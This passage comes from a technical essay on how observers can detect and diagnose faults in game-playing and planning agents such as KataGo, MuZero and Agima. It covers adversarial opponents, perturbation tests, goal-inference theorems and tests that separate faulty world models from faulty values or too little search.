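Every row except the first involves a ring of some kind. In the first, KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's network receives these forbidden moves as input, so it had the information needed to avoid the trap.

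Each row has its own adversary, so the rows can't be compared directly. For example, the adversary that won 81 per cent at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training had stopped helping by then. A second new adversary also stalled against this defender at higher visit counts.

The defences worked against the adversaries they were built for. After nine rounds, KataGo with at least a modest search lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries, but it had not learned to handle rings in general. Human players find the new rings barely different from the old ones and no harder to defend against.

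Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An agent that plays only against itself may never build these rings, and so never learn to judge them. The vision transformer is some evidence for this, because it learned from its own self-play with a different type of network and still had the weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

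The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions. Still, they show that a network's success against one known adversary is weak evidence that it is safe against the next.

### Meaningless stones

An observer can also test an agent for consistency, without a solver or a trained adversary. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real games of Go and added one or two stones that should make no difference. They counted a failure when the agent played well before the change and badly after it.

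A strong Go program, called the examiner, checked that each stone was meaningless, using 800 simulations per move. The examiner's estimate of the chance of winning had to be about the same after playing the stone as after passing. The stones also had to lie inside territory that one side already controlled, which makes the positions easier for people to check.

The examiner could be fooled by the extra stones too, so the researchers gave it a hint. They had it evaluate the new position after the move that was best in the old one:

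$$V'=\max\big(V(s'),\;1-V(s'_{a^*})\big)$$

Here $V(s')$ is the examiner's estimate for the player to move in the changed position, and $s'_{a^*}$ is that position after the old best move $a^*$. The opponent moves next in $s'_{a^*}$, so the estimate for that position has to be subtracted from 1. With this hint, the examiner can be the same program as the agent under test.

With two extra stones, the method found failures in more than 90 per cent of cases for networks without search. For KataGo with 50 simulations, it found them in 58 per cent of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. In one example, KataGo could have captured a large group of white stones, but after the change it saved four of its own stones instead. Amateur players who looked at the failures agreed in 90 per cent of cases that the agent's move was obviously worse.

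The 58 per cent is the share of games in which a search through many possible changes found at least one that worked, so KataGo's rate of mistakes in ordinary play is far lower. Fifty simulations is also a small search, and Lan and colleagues found that more simulations generally made the attack harder.

Wang and colleagues object that the changed positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, so the extra stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. The objection matters for predicting normal games, which may never contain such a position, but it matters less for judging whether the agent is an expert, since the positions are legal and a beginner can find the right move.

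### Why averages hide rare failures

An average score weights each position by how often it occurs in the test games. Suppose an agent wins every game unless it reaches one kind of position, where it always loses, and that this happens once in 10,000 games against ordinary opponents. An opponent who can force that position will beat the agent every time, but the agent's win rate against ordinary opponents is 99.99 per cent, and a test of 1,000 games against them has a 90 per cent chance of showing no losses.

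Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones before their work. Predicting that KataGo would play close to perfect Go would have worked well for all those years, but would then have failed in games against anyone who had read about the method.

Software can look for such failures outside board games too. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that park a car, keep a simulated human body upright and steer around a track. In the parking task, the training log recorded failures in 2.6 per cent of episodes. Many of these failures came from earlier versions of the agent. When the researchers reran most of the situations with the final agent, it failed in only 1.4 per cent, so a hundred random tests would turn up one or two failures.

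DREAMTEST learns a world model of the task and a model of the agent's behaviour from the training log. It then predicts how the agent would do in new situations and picks those where failure looks most likely, which the researchers check in the real simulator. With the same number of checks, its best version found 22 to 79 per cent more new failures than the best earlier method, depending on the task.

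The tester's world model can also be wrong. The simulator catches false alarms, but a failure the model doesn't predict may go unchecked. The method also needs the training log, which the agent's developers have but an opponent usually doesn't. Xu and colleagues did not test MuZero or Dreamer, though their world model is the type Dreamer uses.

### AlphaZero and MuZero under the same training

None of these tests measures how much weaker an agent plays because it has to learn the rules. The closest thing to a direct measurement is to train AlphaZero and MuZero in the same way and compare their strength, but published results for the two usually come from different projects, with different networks and amounts of computation.

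*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) puts both algorithms into one program, with the same system for playing training games and updating the networks, and compares them on 9×9 Go and Othello. More simulations generally made the agents stronger in both games, but which algorithm was better depended on the game. So learning the rules doesn't seem to make an agent consistently weaker.

This fits the earlier results, in which MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero in full-size Go but much weaker in 2048 until its model could represent chance.

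Even a matched comparison changes more than the source of the rules. If learning a model also gives MuZero a better description of each position, that benefit could hide the harm done by the model's errors. A different training recipe might also change which algorithm is stronger. Wu and colleagues found that agents became stronger at both board games, for the same total number of simulations, when training started with few simulations per move and raised the number later.

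Equally strong agents can also make different mistakes. AlphaZero and MuZero could each win half their games against the other whether they misjudge the same positions or different ones. Checking both agents' moves against the Connect Four solver, or training an adversary against each agent, would show where their mistakes differ.

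## Can play alone show that the model is at fault?

An observer can find an agent's mistakes by using a solver or a trained opponent. Finding their cause is harder, because a wrong world model, a different goal, wrong value estimates and too little search can all produce the same move. Varying the game narrows down the possible causes, but only if the observer already assumes something about how the agent plans.

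### One threshold, several explanations

In the shortcut game, taking the exit gives a reward of 0.6 and completing the shortcut gives a reward of 1. Suppose an agent takes every shortcut of up to 16 steps and refuses longer ones. Since the true chance of success is 0.9 per step, its limit should be 4 steps.

The agent's world model may be overconfident. If the model gives each step a success chance p, the agent accepts 16 steps because $p^{16}>0.6$ and refuses 17 because $p^{17}<0.6$. So p lies between 0.9686 and 0.9704. But an agent whose model has the correct chance of 0.9 makes the same choices if it values the prize at 3.24 to 3.60 instead of 1. Combinations of an overconfident model and an overvalued prize also fit, such as a chance of 0.95 and a prize value of about 1.4.

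These explanations come apart when the exit's pay drops to 0.3:

| Agent | Success chance in its model | Worth of the prize to it | Longest shortcut it takes, exit pays 0.6 | Longest shortcut it takes, exit pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9686 to 0.9704 | 1 | 16 | 37 to 40 |
| Mixed | 0.95 | 1.36 to 1.43 | 16 | 29 or 30 |
| Prize-loving | 0.9 | 3.24 to 3.60 | 16 | 22 or 23 |
| Creature of habit | None | None | 16 | 16 |

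If E is the exit's pay and V the worth of the prize, the agent is indifferent at a length of

$$n=\frac{\ln V-\ln E}{-\ln p}$$

Halving E therefore adds $\ln 2/(-\ln p)$ steps to the threshold, whatever V is. This is about 23 steps for p = 0.97 and about 7 for p = 0.9. We can calculate the agent's success chance from the shift in the threshold, and then the value of the prize from the original threshold. As in the LoCA test, this works only if the agent can learn or see the new value of E.

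Some explanations fit the same play no matter how the pay is varied. For example, a gambler might know the true chance but maximise the expected value of its points raised to the power k. It accepts the shortcut if $0.9^n>E^k$, or equivalently if $(0.9^{1/k})^n>E$. If k is between 3.30 and 3.51, the gambler makes the same choices as some overconfident agent at every length and exit pay, and changing the prize doesn't distinguish them either.

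A different kind of gamble distinguishes the two agents. Each agent chooses between 0.6 for certain and a fair coin toss that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The gambler tosses the coin, because it values the certain 0.6 at $0.6^{3.4}\approx0.18$ and the toss at 0.5. The overconfident agent takes the 0.6, provided that its model is right about coins.

### Any goal fits any play

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into moves. The planner includes the agent's false beliefs and its limits in planning, so it covers three of the four faults (the model, the values and the search).

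Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward function, even from knowing what the agent would do in every state.

One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Take an agent in the river game that always fords. Three very simple explanations fit:

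- The agent has no goal, and its planner returns "ford" for any reward function.
- Fording is itself rewarding, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Fording is unpleasant, and the agent takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that reproduces the policy has to contain at least roughly as much information as the policy. These three add almost nothing to that minimum, but a realistic account of a person's goals and biases, they argue, adds a good deal. Reversing both goal and planner also adds little. A chess player who wants to lose and picks the move it rates worst is almost as simple to describe as one who wants to win and picks the move it rates best.

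Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the reversed pair makes the same moves in all of them. Changing the exit's reward worked only because the table included only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions *normative assumptions* and stress that observation alone can't supply them.

For a game-playing program, the assumptions can come from its documentation. Schrittwieser and colleagues published the rewards on which they trained MuZero, so we can set aside the possibility that it is trying to lose. These rewards are much stronger evidence of its goal than its moves are. They don't establish the goal completely, because the discount factor also affects what the agent pursues, and a trained policy may pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training.

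### Estimating a player's model when the goal is known

If the observer knows the goal, inferring the model becomes feasible. That was the situation of Reddy and colleagues when they recovered the slow-motion physics that fitted their Lunar Lander players. A record of play contains the player's states and actions, but not the next state that the player expected. Their method therefore works backwards from the actions. It looks for one transition function $\hat T$, shared by all tasks, and a separate function $Q_i$ for each task i, and minimises

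$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\Big(Q_i(s,a)-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

The first part is small if the recorded actions look sensible under $Q_i$. The second is small if $Q_i$ matches the values a planner would calculate from the model $\hat T$ and reward $R_i$, and ρ sets the weight of this requirement. The tasks have different rewards but share $\hat T$, so an explanation that fits only one task raises the total.

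Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose wrong models they had written themselves. The recovered model became more accurate as they added tasks. It also helped to assume that every outcome the player expects could be produced by some command in the real game, as long as the player's model was fairly close to the truth.

A method that infers the rewards and the model together did better than guessing but much worse than inferring the model from tasks with known rewards. A player's faulty model can just as easily be mistaken for different rewards. A standard method that assumed the player knew the rules inferred the wrong rewards from a misinformed player, but inferred accurate ones when given the player's model.

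The method has two limits for agents such as MuZero. In the continuous tasks, the recovered models had at most seven adjustable numbers, such as engine power and game speed, so they can summarise a large network's errors only crudely. The method also assumes that the player plans almost perfectly within its model, so any other fault appears as an error in $\hat T$. An agent that fords because its value network underrates the bridge would seem to have a model that overestimates either the chance of surviving the ford or the danger of the bridge.

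### Reading probabilities from bets

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) measures individual probabilities more directly. The agents' input includes a goal, which can offer two alternatives. A tester can change the alternatives to find the point where the agent switches from one to the other.

In the river game, for example, the testers could put the token back on the near bank after every crossing and ask the agent to ford the river 20 times. Before starting, the agent has to press the left button to bet that the token will survive at most r crossings, or the right button to bet that it will survive more than r. The agent can't influence the current, so it should bet on the more likely outcome.

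If the token survives half the time, the median number of survivals is 10, so a well-informed agent presses the right button up to r = 9 and the left button from r = 10. An agent whose model gives the token a 0.9 chance of survival switches at r = 18. A switch at 10 implies that the chance in the model is between 0.48 and 0.52, and a switch at 18 implies that it is between 0.87 and 0.92. More crossings would narrow these ranges.

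The main theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't require a perfect agent. It allows a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal of up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The probability $\hat P$ recovered from its choices then differs from the true probability P by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the limit is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. The limit shrinks as n grows, for any δ below 1, so an agent that can handle very long goals, even unreliably, must have a policy that contains accurate probabilities. For rare events, the limit is large relative to their probability, so an agent can be badly wrong about them and still meet the condition.

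This theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes good performance in the real game. The agent whose model uses 0.9 does not meet that assumption. At r = 14 it bets on more than 14 survivals, which wins 2 per cent of the time, although the other bet would win 98 per cent.

For such agents, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does almost as well as possible according to its own world model. The same procedure then returns that model, with the same limit on the error. This version suits the search for a faulty model, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it. If a poor value estimate or a shallow search distorted the agent's bets, the procedure would return wrong probabilities even if its model were right. Some distortions would be visible, because an agent that switches back and forth as r rises is not following any single probability.

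A MuZero trained only on Pong has no input for goals, so a tester can't offer it such bets. Its moves reveal only the comparisons that its one goal requires. In the river game, if nothing else is wrong with the agent, fording shows that the model puts the chance of survival above 0.7, and walking shows that the model puts it below 0.7. A policy can be perfect for one goal without containing any more precise information about the probabilities.

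Richens and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent plays perfectly for all such goals, no procedure can use its policy to narrow down the transition probabilities. Neither theorem covers agents trained for one distant goal. They may have an accurate model, but the first theorem does not guarantee it.

Richens and colleagues randomly generated games with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on recordings of random play. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The average error was low even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so that the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But the setting was very favourable, because the agents saw the whole state and the games were small. Even a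 game of this size has up to 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of questions.

The procedure needs no access to the network, so the evidence it provides is strictly black-box. It shows that the policy contains the probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to work out its moves.

### Scoring the predictions on new moves

An observer usually has a few hundred moves and several candidate explanations, and rarely a complete set of bets. Fitting those moves is only weak evidence for an explanation, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, one can assign a goal and a world model even to an agent that moves at random. The evidence is stronger if the explanation also predicts moves that weren't used to choose it.

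MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, provide a suitable score. They follow Dennett in holding that a goal is worth ascribing to a system as far as it helps to predict what the system does. To measure this, they predict the system's actions from a candidate goal with a formula like those for the two predictions, fit β, and compare the result with random guessing:

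$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log P(a_i\mid s_i)-\log\frac{1}{|A_i|}\Big]$$

Here N is the number of moves and $|A_i|$ is the number of actions available at move i. (MacDermott and colleagues add up the scores of all decisions in an episode, whereas this version takes the average per move.)

In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so G is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a G of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change G, because the fitted β halves.

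MacDermott and colleagues keep the true rules and vary the goal, but an observer can also look for a faulty model by fixing the goal and varying the rules. Suppose a noisier agent plays the shortcut game with an exit reward of 0.6. It takes the 4-step shortcut in 45 of 50 games and the 10-step shortcut in 40 of 50. The observer uses these games only to fit β for each candidate, then lowers the exit reward to 0.3 and offers a 30-step shortcut. The agent takes it in 36 of 50 games.

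| Candidate | Fitted β | Predicted share of shortcuts | G on the new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules, prize worth 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Model with a chance of 0.97, prize worth 1 | 8.5 | 70% | 0.10 |
| True rules, prize worth 3.4 | 1.6 | 44% | −0.06 |

The 50 new choices are about 3,000 times more probable under the overconfident model than under the inflated prize. The overconfident model now fits better than two other explanations, but a third could fit better still. The gambler, for instance, isn't in the table and would need its own test. The choice of new games also matters. Fifty more games with 4 steps and an exit of 0.6 would hardly have distinguished the overconfident model from the inflated prize, because both predict that the agent will usually take the shortcut there.

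MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about their measure, which describes behaviour only in the recorded situations. They suggest that an agent's true goal might keep predicting its behaviour when the situation changes, while a goal that fits by coincidence would not. They leave this to future work.

Their experiments also show why easy positions are uninformative. When they enlarged the goal area on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the score of optimal play fell. This is because success is weaker evidence of what an agent is trying to do when there are more ways to succeed.

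Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a score is not an objective property of the agent, because it measures how well the agent fits a formal description that somebody chose. They ask, for example, how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. If all the mouse's paths lead to the same result, random wandering is optimal, and a score of 0 doesn't show whether the mouse cares about the result. If two mice are competing for the cheese, a move away from it may be a bluff, and the observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other.

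These objections count against a claim such as "MuZero is goal-directed to degree 0.4". They matter less when we only compare the accuracy of two stated predictions about the same moves. But the last objection applies in full to board games, where an observer who assumes a perfect opponent may mistake a well-judged gamble against a weak opponent for an error in the agent's model.

### Seven tests for four faults

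Each test in the table below changes one thing about the game or the agent. The entries describe what happens to a departure from the best play if the agent has only the fault named at the top of the column.

| Test | Another goal | Wrong world model | Wrong values | Too little search | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More search | Stays | Stays or grows | Usually shrinks | Shrinks | Control of the search budget |
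| Changed rewards | Agent follows its own goal, whatever the new score | Agent replans, with the same misprediction | Agent repeats old moves until it relearns the values | Agent adapts only if the change is within its search | Control of the rewards, and an agent that learns or sees them |
| Solved positions | Errors where the two goals favour different moves | Errors where one mechanic matters | Errors in kinds of position that training neglected | Errors where the result is far away | Moves and a solver |
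| Trained opponent | Opponent offers bait | Opponent uses the mispredicted mechanic | Opponent steers into misjudged positions | Opponent sets traps beyond the search | Moves, from many games against an unchanging agent |
| Rare states | No more errors than usual | More errors | More errors | No more errors at equal depth | Moves, from chosen starting positions |
| Altered mechanics (same odds, different gamble) | Stays | Disappears if the model predicts the new mechanic | Disappears if the new values are right | Stays if the result is equally far away | Control of the rules, and an agent that knows both mechanics |
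| Exact rules in place of the model | Stays | Disappears or shrinks | Usually stays | Stays | Access to the agent's program |

Only the tests that use solved positions, trained opponents and rare states rely on moves alone, and none of the three can isolate the model as the cause. A trained opponent can exploit any of the four faults, and one beat KataGo even though KataGo has the exact rules. Testing rare states separates the two learned faults from the other two but not from each other, because MuZero's model and its values both tend to be least accurate where it has seldom played.

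In the shortcut game, wrong values can lead to nearly the same play as a wrong model. Suppose an agent has the correct chance of 0.9, looks one step ahead, and then uses a value network that rates m remaining steps at $0.97^m$. It accepts up to 14 steps when the exit pays 0.6, and up to 37 when it pays 0.3. The threshold rises by 23 steps, as it would if the model were overconfident.

More search distinguishes them. If the agent looks three steps ahead, its limit for the 0.6 exit falls from 14 to 9, and with five steps it falls to 4, the correct value. An agent with 0.97 in its model would keep a limit of 16 however far ahead it looked. The result is less clear in a large game, as the budget sweeps with MuZero showed.

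Replacing the learned model with the exact rules is the most direct test, but the model may still be at fault if play doesn't improve. Training may have copied the model's earlier errors into the policy prior or the values, where they remain after the replacement. For a policy trained inside a model, such as Dreamer's, the test has to compare training in the model with training in the real game, which Kieto did not do.

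The tests are more useful together. If an agent's departures from optimal play persist with a longer search, but disappear when a different mechanic offers the same odds and when the agent plans with the exact rules, only a wrong model explains all three results. Changing the search or the rules used for planning requires control of the agent, and changing the mechanic requires control of the game. An opponent who sees only the moves may predict the agent's next mistake very well without knowing its cause.

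### Agents that display their predictions

Some recent agents produce a picture of what they expect as part of choosing a move, which gives an observer a little internal evidence without access to the network. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that generates each short block of actions together with a video of the expected result, so an observer can compare the video with what actually happens.

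Sidorov and colleagues tested it in simulation on 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks. It had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task in tidy scenes. They tested it in similar scenes and in altered ones with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, then reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting.

In 19 of the 20 failures in familiar scenes, the controller had predicted the outcome correctly. For example, it predicted that it would stack the blocks in the wrong order, and then did so. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from errors in perception or prediction. In some of these, the predicted video did not match what happened. In others, the controller misidentified another object as its target and correctly predicted that it would grasp that object.

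An observer who saw only the movements would have recorded 40 dropped, misplaced or missed objects. The videos make wrong prediction an unlikely cause of most failures in familiar scenes. The samples are small, so the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 99 per cent in familiar scenes and from 43 to 82 per cent in altered ones. Each video also covers only a short sequence of actions. A controller can correctly predict where a block will land but fail to predict that this makes the next step impossible.

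A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In familiar scenes, success rates were between 86 and 96 per cent, except among the 6 per cent of attempts with the least accurate videos. In altered scenes, the rate fell from 85 per cent for attempts with the most accurate videos to 27 per cent for those with the least accurate. Failure might itself make an attempt harder to predict, so Sidorov and colleagues also judged the videos by their first 100 steps alone. In altered scenes, attempts whose videos were accurate over those steps still succeeded twice as often as attempts whose videos were poor.

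A displayed prediction could still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing the action. To find out, one can replace the prediction and see whether the actions change. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports this test for Agima, a model that proposes a move, draws the expected result, and looks at its own drawing before proposing the next move. It saw the real game only once every five moves. The researchers replaced its drawings with grey images, with the last real image, or with true images of what the proposed moves would lead to:

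| Images between real observations | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own drawings | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Last real image | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True images | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

The figures are success rates for the version of Agima produced by the first stage of training, tested in harder settings than that stage used. The drop with grey or outdated images suggests that the drawings guide the moves, but such images may also confuse a model that has never had to plan with them.

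In the last row, the same trained model receives correct predictions in place of its own, which makes this a version of the test with exact rules. In Pacman, the success rate more than doubles, so wrong predictions caused a large share of the failures. In Sokoban, it rises by only three percentage points. Agima still fails at 57 per cent of the puzzles when every prediction is correct, so most of its failures there must come from how it chooses moves.
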